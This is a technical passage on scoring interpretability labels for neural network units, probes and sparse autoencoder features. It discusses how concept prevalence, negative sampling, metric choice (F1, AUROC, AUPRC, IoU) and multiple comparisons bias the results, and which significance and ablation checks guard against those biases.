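For images, researchers can generate examples of a label instead of searching for them. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) gives the label to an image generator and compares the unit's activity on the generated pictures with its activity on a control set of natural images, typically balanced across the dataset's classes. It reports two scores, AUROC and the mean activation difference divided by the standard deviation of the unit's activity on the controls. *LINE* (2026) still uses CoSy as a benchmark.

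Kopf and colleagues checked CoSy on output units, whose correct labels they knew. For ResNet-18, correct labels had an average AUROC of 0.98 and random labels 0.47. The units also responded similarly to generated and natural pictures, though slightly more strongly to the generated ones. These checks show that CoSy can distinguish a correct label from an unrelated one, which is much easier than distinguishing "dog" from "beagle".

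The difficulty comes from control images that contain the concept. In this invented example, a tenth of the control images show dogs, drawn from 100 breeds, and a unit responds to all dogs and nothing else. A beagle activates the unit more than a dog of another breed does 80% of the time. The table gives the AUROC of two labels.

| Control images | "dog" | "beagle" |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.95 | 0.98 |
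| Without images that fit the label | 1.00 | 0.98 |

With all the control images included, generated dogs have to outrank natural dogs, which they do only half the time. This lowers the score of "dog", even though the unit is behaving as the label predicts. Generated beagles usually outrank the same natural dogs, so "beagle" scores higher than "dog". Removing the control images that fit each label makes "dog" score higher instead.

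This bias towards narrow labels is general. With a fixed control set, AUROC is the share of controls that a generated picture outranks, averaged over all the generated pictures. If the pictures for "dog" are a mixture of breeds, the score for "dog" is a weighted average of the breeds' scores, so at least one breed must score at least as high as "dog". The same is true of the mean activation difference.

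Removing the controls that fit the label requires identifying them, and avoiding that work was one reason to generate images. A model that scores how well a text fits an image could remove the most obvious cases with little effort. This would correct the unfair penalty for "dog", but "beagle" would still not be penalized for leaving out the other breeds.

Generated inputs also tend to be typical examples. EleutherAI notes that a language model asked to write sentences for the broad explanation "stop" might write only ones with "don't stop". All of them would activate the feature, so the explanation would look correct.

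### Oversampling with a correction

Researchers can include many active inputs in a sample without distorting the score if they correct for how they drew it. *Beyond Top Activations* does this for human ratings of image labels. In an earlier version of the paper, Oikarinen and colleagues explain that most concepts are so rare that a small uniform sample may contain no examples, which makes the correlation impossible to estimate.

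Suppose a concept is present in 50 of 50,000 images. A uniform sample of 180 images would contain none of them 84% of the time. Now suppose a model that needs little compute picks out 500 images that might show the concept, including all 50 that do. Researchers draw 90 images from these 500 and 90 from the other 49,500.

The new sample contains nine images with the concept on average, which gives an unweighted estimate of 5%. Weighting each image by the number of images it represents corrects this estimate. That weight is 500 / 90, or about 5.6, for the first group and 550 for the second. The nine images then represent 9 × 5.6, or about 50 images, which is the correct number. The same weights correct the average activity and the correlation.

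The study uses a smoother version called importance sampling. Ideally, the probability of drawing each image would be proportional to the size of its contribution to the correlation, which is largest when the unit's activity and the concept's presence are both far from their averages. The concept's presence is unknown before the ratings, so the team estimates it with SigLIP. They also draw a fifth of the sample uniformly, in case SigLIP has missed something. Each image's weight is its probability under uniform sampling divided by its probability under the actual sampling.

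This weighting increases the effect of rater mistakes. In the example above, one wrong "yes" in the second group would add 550 images to the concept. At the study's estimated error rate of 23%, a single rater would wrongly answer "yes" for about 21 of those 90 images, which would add more than 11,000 images.

The team therefore collects three ratings per image and uses Bayes' rule to combine them with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 5%, two "yes" votes out of three give a probability of only 15%, and three give 66%. A majority vote would count the concept as present in both cases.

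Importance sampling cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, and better use of ratings cut the number of ratings by a factor of about 3. Together they reduced the cost for 1,000 pairs of units and labels from roughly $90,000 to $2,160.

Before the human study, the team compared labelling methods automatically, using SigLIP to detect whether each concept was present. These are the average correlations for some of the methods, with one concept per label.

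| Method | How it chooses a label | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, with SigLIP | Fits the whole range of activity | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Linear Explanations, with dataset labels | Fits the whole range of activity | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches top images to a list of concepts | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| INVERT | Maximises AUROC | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| MAIA | A language model runs experiments on the unit | 0.14 | 0.15 |
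| DnD | A language model describes top images | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Network Dissection | Maximises IoU on Broden | 0.12 | 0.03 |

MAIA and DnD, the two methods built on large language models, did not beat the simpler CLIP-Dissect here or in the human study. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to the two methods' overly specific labels and to the quality of their descriptions, which varies more from unit to unit. A test that used only top images would not have penalised the overly specific labels.

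The lead of Linear Explanations is less certain than the low correlations in the human study, which were about 0.2 at best. Its best version is trained with SigLIP, and the team also used SigLIP to score the automated comparison and to set the prior for the human ratings. When they replaced that prior with a uniform one, Linear Explanations still came first for both networks, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant.

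The same approach could work for sparse autoencoder features. Paulo and colleagues already use a small embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, to measure how well a text matches an explanation. Researchers could use such a model to rank a large corpus by similarity to the explanation, then oversample the closest matches and weight the results. In the invented case with a detected share of 0.04, 100 random texts contain about two that the explanation flags. If the closest 5% of the corpus included all the flagged texts, 100 texts from that part would contain about 42, of which only two would be active. Those 42 texts would be enough to show that the label is much too broad.

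## Scoring probes and sparse autoencoder features

To build a probe, researchers start with a concept, such as "this text is in French", rather than the usual approach of starting with a unit and looking for a concept that describes it. They collect inputs with and without the concept, then train a small classifier on the network's activations to distinguish the two groups. Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder feature as the classifier, with no training on the concept, by searching the autoencoder for the feature whose activity best predicts the concept.

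Researchers use the resulting scores to support claims such as "the model represents French better than legal language" or "layer 2 represents grammar better than layer 1". But the scores also depend on several things other than how well the model represents a concept, so a higher score alone doesn't establish such a claim.

### One probe at four prevalences

Suppose a probe detects 90% of the inputs that have a concept and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The table shows its scores on test sets that differ only in the concept's prevalence.

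| Prevalence | Explained share | F1 | Correlation | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.925 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.925 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.925 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.925 |

If 1% of 10,000 inputs contain the concept, the probe correctly detects 90 of those 100 and raises 495 false alarms on the other 9,900. If "French" makes up half of one test set and "legal language" makes up 1% of another, the F1 scores can be 0.92 for French and 0.26 for legal language even when the model separates both concepts equally well.

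Which column to use depends on the claim. Balanced accuracy and AUROC suit claims about how well the activations separate two groups. F1 suits the claim that a feature's activity means the concept is present, because any false alarm, whatever its cause, is evidence against that claim.

The score of an uninformative classifier also depends on prevalence. A random ranking has a precision equal to the prevalence at every threshold, so its AUPRC also equals the prevalence. A classifier that flags everything has an F1 of 2*c* / (1 + *c*) at a prevalence of *c*.

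| Prevalence | AUROC | AUPRC | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

An F1 of 0.6 is therefore worse than flagging everything at a prevalence of 50%, but 30 times better at 1%.

### Which negatives the probe sees

Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for over 100 concepts on seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their probes are sparse, meaning each can use at most *k* neurons. With *k* = 1, the probe uses only the neuron that best predicts the concept. The team chose F1 as the main score because they cared more about the inputs with the concept than about those without it. They also computed the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is Pearson correlation for two yes/no lists, and got largely the same results.

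The choice of negative examples matters as well as prevalence. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with the concept "politician". If the dataset contains only people's names, a probe cannot distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for politics in general. If the negatives are random tokens, it cannot distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for people, since few random tokens are names.

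One neuron in the study had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers when scored against random tokens from elsewhere. But paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations, so its F1 on all of the text cannot exceed 0.67. The other activations were on section titles, which are too rare among random tokens to affect the first score.

A low score for a single neuron is also ambiguous, because the model may represent the concept with several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a model could represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. None of the three would score well alone, but a probe with *k* = 3 would. Concepts can also be split across sparse autoencoder features. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), the F1 for "tench", a kind of fish, rose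 from 0.446 with one feature to 0.768 with five. For one-star restaurant and shop reviews on Yelp, combining three features raised the F1 only from 0.541 to 0.590. Comparing concepts by their best single feature therefore penalises those that the autoencoder has split up.

### Subtracting what the probe learns by itself

A powerful enough probe can learn a task that the network has not solved. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The real task was labeling each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random part of speech and used that label wherever the word appeared. They drew the random labels with the same frequencies as the real ones, so guessing common labels helps about equally in both tasks.

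A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

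The probe with a hidden layer has the highest accuracy, but it memorises random labels nearly as well. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

Layer 1 appears to represent parts of speech slightly better than layer 2 when probes are scored by accuracy, but clearly worse when they are scored by selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from layer 1, which helps with both part-of-speech tagging and the control task. If so, the control score depends on the layer as well as the probe.

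*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on random ones. Its own type of probe reached 74.48% on random labels, 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, which contradicts the paper's other tests. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a network's representations cannot help with random labels. Selectivity is therefore more convincing for choosing between probes on one layer than for ranking layers.

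Later work adapts the control to the shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a state copied from a model's written reasoning will lead it to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

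### Autoencoder probes with few positives

One might expect sparse autoencoders to help most when positive examples are scarce, since a probe has little left to learn if a feature already matches the concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes/no datasets, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a linear probe on them. They compared these probes with five methods that use the model's activations directly.

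To make the comparison fair, they chose the best method for each dataset on validation data and then recorded its AUROC on test data. They did this with and without the autoencoder probes as options. With balanced classes, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including these probes slightly lowered the average AUROC. They then varied the share of positives from 5% to 95% in 19 steps, in both the training and test data. The autoencoder probes made no meaningful difference at any step.

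AUROC was a good choice here because F1 would have risen with the share of positives even if the probes had stayed the same. But a prevalence of 5% is still high compared with that of many concepts, and AUROC does not measure how reliably a feature's activity indicates a rare concept.

The study also found single features that scored high for the wrong reasons. One separated English sentences that mention a living room from those that don't with an AUROC of 0.99, but the score fell to 0.64 when the team translated the sentences into French. Another distinguished AI-written text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, mainly by responding to punctuation, because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop.

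Errors in the labels can have the opposite effect. A feature that responds to ungrammatical sentences had an AUROC of only 0.76 on a standard grammar dataset, partly because some of the dataset's labels were wrong. Many of the sentences on which the feature and the labels disagreed were ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models classified 25% of the dataset's labels as wrong.

### Changing the dataset changes the concept's score

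In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons of a scene-recognition network, once with each of two image collections in Broden. The two labels were very different for 60 of the neurons.

| Neuron | Label and IoU with ADE20K | Label and IoU with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant, 0.082 | potted plant, 0.194 |
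| 446 | pool table, 0.193 | television, 0.086 |
| 257 | tent, 0.042 | bus, 0.279 |
| 239 | pool table, 0.069 | horse, 0.171 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections are responsible. Dogs, for example, have a base rate of 12.0% in Pascal and 0.5% in ADE20K. The neurons might also respond to both concepts, but the researchers note that the label from one collection usually scores below 0.04 in the other. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because a rare concept can score below 0.04 even if the neuron responds to it.

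Linear probes for 32 concepts, trained separately on ADE20K and Pascal, had average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88 respectively. Yet the two probes for a concept pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. A high AUROC shows that some direction separates the concept in that dataset, but a different direction may work better on another dataset.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked whether the concepts in an explanation are easier to learn than the class they explain. If "bathroom" is harder to learn than "bathtub", it makes sense to explain "bathroom" with "bathtub". Because scenes and concepts differ in prevalence, the team used normalised average precision, a form of AUPRC that calculates precision as if every concept had the same prevalence, here 1 in 365.

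The median normalised score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than "toilet" (39.9%), "shower" (18.8%) or "bathtub" (11.1%). Normalisation rules out prevalence in the test data as the explanation, but the comparison is still uneven because a whole network was trained to recognise the scene classes, while the concepts had only a linear classifier on another network's features. The result is good evidence that these concepts are hard to read from the features, but it is not good evidence that a network learns "bathroom" before "bathtub".

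### The dispute over AUPRC

Many researchers recommend AUPRC for rare concepts. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), for example, uses it to test dictionaries of visual features because each test compares one class with all the rest and is therefore highly imbalanced. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that it is wrong to call AUPRC the better score under imbalance. They found 424 papers that do so, 167 of them without a citation.

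Their argument starts from two formulas. For each positive case, let *f* be the share of negatives that score above it and *q* the share of all cases that do. Averaging over the positives,

AUROC = 1 − average of *f*

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *c*) × average of (*f* / *q*).

The important difference is the division by *q*. Near the top of the ranking *q* is small, so false positives there count for much more. This invented example uses a ranking of two positives and eight negatives, and AUPRC is the mean of the precision values at the two positives.

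| Ranks of the two positives | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 10 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 and 9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Moving either positive example up one place raises AUROC by the same amount, but it raises AUPRC by 0.25 at the top of the ranking and by 0.01 at the bottom. McDermott and colleagues prove that this difference between the metrics holds in general, whether or not the classes are imbalanced.

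AUPRC can be unfair when the data contain groups with different prevalences. Cases from the higher-prevalence group tend to have higher scores, so AUPRC gives more credit for improvements in that group. In a simulation with prevalences of 5% and 1%, repeatedly choosing the change that most improved AUPRC helped the higher-prevalence group much more. In the more realistic of two versions, the other group's AUROC fell. Choosing by AUROC improved both groups. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, but the expected bias appeared as the difference in prevalence grew. The proof for groups also assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate for the lower-prevalence group, and a neuron's raw activity isn't meant to be a probability.

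The same bias could affect probes. Suppose researchers are choosing which layer to probe for French, and 5% of their web pages but only 1% of their code comments are French. If they compare layers by AUPRC, they will tend to pick the one that works better on web pages.

Still, McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when avoiding false positives is important and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in document search. Interpreting a feature is often closer to this case, because researchers read its strongest activations to check whether they show the concept. Consistent with this, Oikarinen and colleagues found that AUPRC penalises overly broad labels, while AUROC often does not.

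Neither side's argument justifies comparing AUPRC between concepts. McDermott and colleagues consider the choice between models on one task, where the chance level is the same for every model. In *Beyond SAEs*, the tasks range from 1,000 object classes to seven facial emotions, so the average chance level ranges from 0.001 to 0.14. Comparing two dictionaries on the same task is fine, but to claim that a dictionary represents emotions better than objects, researchers would need to hold prevalence constant across concepts, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did.

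### Concepts that span many positions

A concept may cover a long stretch of the input while a feature responds to only a small part of it. Simon and Zou (2024) found this in proteins, which are chains of amino acids. In *InterPLM*, they trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a protein language model, and compared the features with 433 concepts from the Swiss-Prot database. Many of these concepts are domains, sections of a protein with a particular structure or function.

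One feature is active on two positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain in the test set and nowhere else. Its precision is perfect, but each domain is hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall is 0.011 and its F1 is 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore count precision per amino acid and recall per domain:

precision = active positions inside the concept / all active positions

recall = domains with at least one active position / all domains.

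The feature's recall and F1 both become 1. Like scoring per lesion in medical imaging, this gives credit for finding an object even if the feature doesn't outline it. Measuring precision per amino acid still penalises activity outside the domain.

The new F1 no longer distinguishes a feature that marks two positions from one that marks the whole domain. "Tyrosine recombinase domain" correctly describes where the feature is active, but the label is much too broad for two positions. The adjusted score also favors long domains, since random activity is more likely to hit them. Suppose an unrelated feature is active on 2% of positions at random, and a concept covers 40% of all amino acids in domains of 180. The feature hits 97% of the domains by chance, and its F1 is 0.57, which is above the 0.5 cut-off that Simon and Zou use. For a concept that covers 1% of amino acids, low precision would keep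 the F1 at 0.02.

In text, researchers more often combine a feature's activity over the whole span before scoring it. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activity over a passage to find neurons that respond to French. They warn that this average cannot distinguish a neuron that responds to French nouns from one that responds to French verbs, so they checked individual tokens afterwards.

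The way a method combines token positions can also decide a comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues first gave probes only the last token of each text, and autoencoder probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When they gave the autoencoder probes each feature's maximum over all tokens, the share rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines also used all tokens, through a method that learned how to weight them, so more than half of the autoencoder probes' apparent success had come from having more text than the baselines.

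### The best of ten thousand features

A trained probe produces one score per concept, while searching an autoencoder produces thousands, and researchers keep the highest, which is partly due to luck. Suppose researchers test 10,000 units on 10,000 inputs, and the units are unrelated to the concept and to each other. The table gives the typical AUROC of the best unit.

| Inputs with the concept | Units with varying activity on every input | Features active on 1% of inputs |
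|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

The true value is 0.5 in every case. With ten positive inputs, a sparse feature has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being active on at least three of them, so at least one of the 10,000 features probably is. That feature has an F1 of 0.055, about 30 times the average for sparse features. With 1,000 positive inputs, the best F1 is only about twice the average.

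The best score a feature reaches by chance is higher in larger autoencoders. For units with varying activity and 100 positive inputs, going from 10,000 units to a million raises the best chance AUROC from 0.61 to 0.64. Because real features are correlated, the effective number of independent attempts is smaller than the number of features.

Simon and Zou searched about 22 million combinations per layer (10,240 features, 433 concepts and five activation thresholds). To guard against chance matches, they chose matches on 25,000 proteins, scored them again on another 25,000, and counted a feature only if its F1 was above 0.5 in both halves. A chance match is unlikely to pass both times, though the protection is weaker if closely related proteins ended up in both halves.

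By this count, up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. But each layer has 32 times as many features as neurons, so the shares that matched are much closer, at 25% of features and 14% of neurons. The difference in the number of distinct concepts matched, 143 against 15, is more impressive, although having more candidates helps there too. Features from a copy of the model with shuffled weights matched no biological concepts, but hundreds of them matched individual amino acid types. The biological matches therefore depend on what the model learned, while a match with an amino acid may reflect only the input.

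Choosing the best-scoring layer raises the reported score in the same way. When Gurnee and colleagues compared models of different sizes, they reported each model's highest test F1 across its layers, which gives models with more layers a slight advantage.

### Probing as a benchmark

Researchers also use probing scores to decide which autoencoder is better. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for this purpose. SAEBench includes two sparse probing tests, one with five datasets and a later one with the 113 that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled. Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single runs that is reliable at 95% confidence.

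| Test | Mean accuracy | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| 5 datasets, five features | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.008 |

Training an autoencoder also involves chance, so repeating the test is not enough. Chanin trained four similar designs with three seeds each. On the five-dataset test with one feature, a different design scored best with each seed. The larger test detected a real but small difference between the designs.

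To check whether the scores track quality, Chanin used *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features, some much more common than others. Across autoencoders, accuracy with one feature had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the learned directions matched the true ones, but only 0.31 with F1, which measures whether each feature is active at the right times.

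Chanin's explanation is that a probe sets its own threshold, so it can ignore weak activity on the wrong inputs. The tests also use equal numbers of positives and negatives, which hides much of the effect of the remaining false positives. A feature that catches 90% of positives and wrongly responds to 5% of negatives has an accuracy of 0.925 in such a test, but an F1 of 0.26 if the true feature is present in 1% of ordinary inputs. Averaging F1 over features, as *SynthSAEBench* does, accounts for this effect, but it also scores an autoencoder lower on rare features than on common ones with the same error rates.

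The balanced test has another problem when each probe uses 16 features. Nearly every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99 accuracy on single true features, even though the average match between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

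## Checking whether a label survives a change of score

A label may rank first under one score because of that score's bias. Researchers can check for this, starting with tests that need only the masks they already have.

### Comparing the overlap with chance

If a label scores highest only because its concept covers many locations, its overlap with the unit should be close to what chance predicts. In the "grey" and "lamp" example, the unit overlaps with grey at 2,200 locations, where chance predicts 2,000, and with lamps at 25, where chance predicts 2.5. If all locations were independent, the standard deviation of the overlap would be about 35 for grey and 1.6 for lamps, which would put the grey overlap about 6 standard deviations above chance and the lamp overlap about 14.

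Both associations would be highly significant, yet neither label describes the unit. For two yes/no masks, the distance from chance in standard deviations is roughly the correlation times the square root of the number of locations. With a million locations, "grey" is 6 standard deviations from chance with a correlation of only 0.006. With 60,000 images and label maps of 112 by 112 pixels, even a correlation of 0.0001 would be significant, so a tiny p-value is weak evidence that a label fits well.

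The independence assumption is also wrong, because lamps and the unit's activity both come in patches. Suppose that both masks in the example consist of 25-pixel blocks, so there are only 40,000 independent locations. The whole overlap with lamps is then a single block, and unrelated masks would overlap at least that much about one time in ten. The overlap with grey is only 1.2 standard deviations above chance, so neither result is still significant.

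Shuffling whole masks avoids the assumption because it keeps the patches together. Researchers can pair each image's unit mask with the concept mask of another random image, compute the score, and repeat this many times. They can also slide one mask across the image, wrapping whatever leaves one edge around to the opposite edge.

Ecologists use the sliding method, called torus translation, to test whether a tree species prefers a habitat. *Species–habitat associations in an old-growth temperate forest in northeastern China* slides a habitat map to 30 × 25 positions and repeats this with rotated and mirrored versions, for 3,000 arrangements, including the true one. A species counts as positively associated with a habitat if its density there on the true map is higher than in 97.5% of the arrangements.

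Sliding keeps each mask in its own image, so it tests only whether the positions match. It can't test a scene label, because the label's mask covers the whole image and sliding doesn't change it. Pairing masks from different images also tests whether the unit is active in the right images.

How reliable a shuffle test is depends on how well the shuffle preserves the data's structure. Neuroscientists test brain maps by projecting them onto a sphere and rotating them. Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025) found in *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps* that the projection distorts distances, which causes more false positives when the maps are smoother. Sliding a flat image avoids this distortion, but it cuts objects at the edges and can put the sky below the ground.

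*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) examined tests for concept vectors, which are directions in activation space that separate inputs with a concept from inputs without it. The t-test in TCAV, a popular method, had a false positive rate of 100% on the concepts considered, while a test that shuffles the labels had a rate of 0%.

Each shuffle should also repeat the search for the best concept. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does this when it compares two models by their best-matching pair of layers. In each of 500 shuffles, it scores every pair of layers again and keeps the highest score. To check a unit's label, researchers would score every concept in the vocabulary in each shuffle, keep the highest score, and test whether the label's real score is higher than 95% of those.

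### The significance test in INVERT

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, built a significance test into INVERT, a labelling method that needs labels only for whole images. INVERT usually averages a unit's activity over each image, then looks for the concept, or combination of concepts, with the highest AUROC, treating the concept as the ground truth.

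This AUROC is a rescaled version of the statistic in the Mann–Whitney test, a standard way to check whether two groups of numbers differ. For one unit in ViT-B-16, a poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels all had p-values below 0.005.

For an unrelated concept present in *m* of *n* images, the AUROC has a standard deviation of

√((*n* + 1) / (12*m*(*n* − *m*))).

Bykov and colleagues used 50,000 ImageNet images, 50 per class. An AUROC above about 0.58 is therefore significant at the 5% level for a single class, but a concept present in half of the images needs only 0.505.

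The p-value also isn't adjusted for the fact that INVERT chose each label from 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories. If a unit were unrelated to all of them, the best match would typically have an AUROC of about 0.63 and a p-value of about 0.001. Dividing the 5% significance level by 1,473 to correct for the search raises the AUROC needed for significance to about 0.67. Many of INVERT's labels have AUROCs well above this.

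INVERT's AUROC does not penalise labels for being too narrow, and without restrictions the highest-scoring label is usually a single class. Users can therefore set a minimum and a maximum prevalence for labels, with the maximum no higher than 0.5. These are the labels for one ResNet-18 unit as the minimum rises.

| Label | Prevalence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Recreational vehicle, trailer truck or garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
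| Recreational vehicle or truck, but not pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| Public transport or motor vehicle, but not car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

All three labels suggest that the unit responds to large vehicles, but how broad the label is depends on the minimum. Researchers can't tell from the test which minimum is right, so they should report the one they used with the label.

Even a strongly significant label can be wrong if the vocabulary lacks the right concept. INVERT labelled another ResNet-18 unit "African chameleon", and the label passed the significance test. When Bykov and colleagues added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUROC of 0.99.

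### Ranking the concepts again

Researchers can check how much a label depends on the score by ranking the concepts again under a score with a different bias. Dice would add no information after IoU, because it ranks concepts in the same order. Correlation is more informative because it changes the order, putting "lamp" ahead of "grey". Agreement between two scores supports a label but doesn't prove it right, since both scores use the same vocabulary and "African chameleon" might have won under either.

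Reporting the top few concepts with their scores shows how close the scores are. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a way to test whether the top concept's lead is large enough to trust. It draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, and labels the unit again. After 100 repetitions, it reports the most frequent labels, adding more until they account for at least 95 of the runs.

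Suppose the 25 lamp pixels in the example all come from one image. That image appears at least twice in about 26% of the new datasets, and "lamp" has the higher IoU in those. "Grey" scores higher in most of the others, so the reported set contains both labels.

The paper guarantees that the set is likely to contain the right concept, but only if the vocabulary includes that concept and it scores higher than the others by some margin. The required margin grows with the size of the vocabulary. For IoU with an effective sample size of 2,505, as in the earlier example, the largest error at 95% confidence is 0.03 for one concept and 0.05 for the best of 1,000. We can then be 95% confident that the right concept will rank first only if it leads by 0.09, which is more than many units' IoU.

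Stability also doesn't make a label correct, since a method that gave every unit the same label would be perfectly stable. On ResNet-50 units, Network Dissection gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect, but CLIP-Dissect sometimes captured concepts that Network Dissection missed.

### Explained share, detected share and edited images

Researchers should report the explained and detected shares alongside any single score, and give the chance level for each. The chance level is the concept's prevalence for the explained share and the unit's activation rate for the detected share.

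| | Explained share | By chance | Detected share | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.0055 | 0.005 |
| Lamp | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) warns that automated scores for sparse autoencoder features depend too much on recall (here, the explained share), so broad explanations score well even when inaccurate.

Both shares can be high for a concept that often appears alongside the one the unit responds to. To check, *LINE* uses an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from a photograph while keeping the rest of the scene, then measures the unit's activity again. If removing the pillow from a bedroom has no effect, "pillow" is probably the wrong label. If the activity falls, the pillow mattered in that image, but the unit may also respond to other things, and the edit may have changed more than the pillow.

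### Comparing like with like

Researchers often compare layers or models by counting the units or concepts that pass an IoU cut-off of 0.04, so the counts depend on the cut-off and on everything that affects IoU. Bau and colleagues (2020) found that units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 matched 51 objects and 22 parts, while units two layers earlier matched 28 objects and 25 parts. Both layers have a 14 by 14 grid and a 1% activation rate, so they have the same chance levels and ceilings for IoU.

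Comparing these counts with those from 2017 would be less fair. At an activation rate of 1%, the cut-off admits concepts with a prevalence of 0.0004 to 0.25, instead of 0.0002 to 0.125. The team also added each object's top, bottom, left and right halves to the vocabulary as separate parts, so about four-fifths of the concepts are now parts.

Mask quality also differs between kinds of concept. The segmentation network that supplied the masks had a mean IoU of 23.4% on objects and 54.2% on materials, so even a unit that outlined an object perfectly would tend to score lower than one that outlined a material perfectly.

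Comparing layers within groups of concepts of similar size and frequency removes much of this problem. Suppose layer A has detectors for 60 large concepts and 10 small ones, while layer B has detectors for 30 of each. Layer A has the higher total, 70 to 60, but layer B detects three times as many small concepts. Researchers can also repeat the count with several cut-offs, or replace 0.04 with a separate cut-off for each concept, based on shuffled masks. Grouping concepts this way still doesn't show whether small concepts score badly because of the metric or because the network represents them badly.

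### Removing the unit

These checks all measure how a unit's activity relates to a concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that Network Dissection does not show whether a unit plays the concept's role in the network. Removing the unit provides evidence about whether it does.

Removing a unit can have a misleadingly small effect on overall accuracy, so *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) also measures the loss of accuracy on each class. Bau and colleagues did this for a VGG-16 network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They set units in the last convolutional layer to zero, without retraining, and tested how well the network could distinguish one class from the rest. Guessing gives 50% on this test.

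| Units removed | Ski resort against the rest | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resort | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resort | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the four most important units lowered ski resort accuracy to 64.0%. The team had ranked the units by their effect on training images, without using the labels, and these four were labeled snow, mountains, houses and trees. This supports the labels, but only roughly. A unit that responds to any white slope would also matter for ski resorts, so the test can't distinguish "snow" from "white slope".

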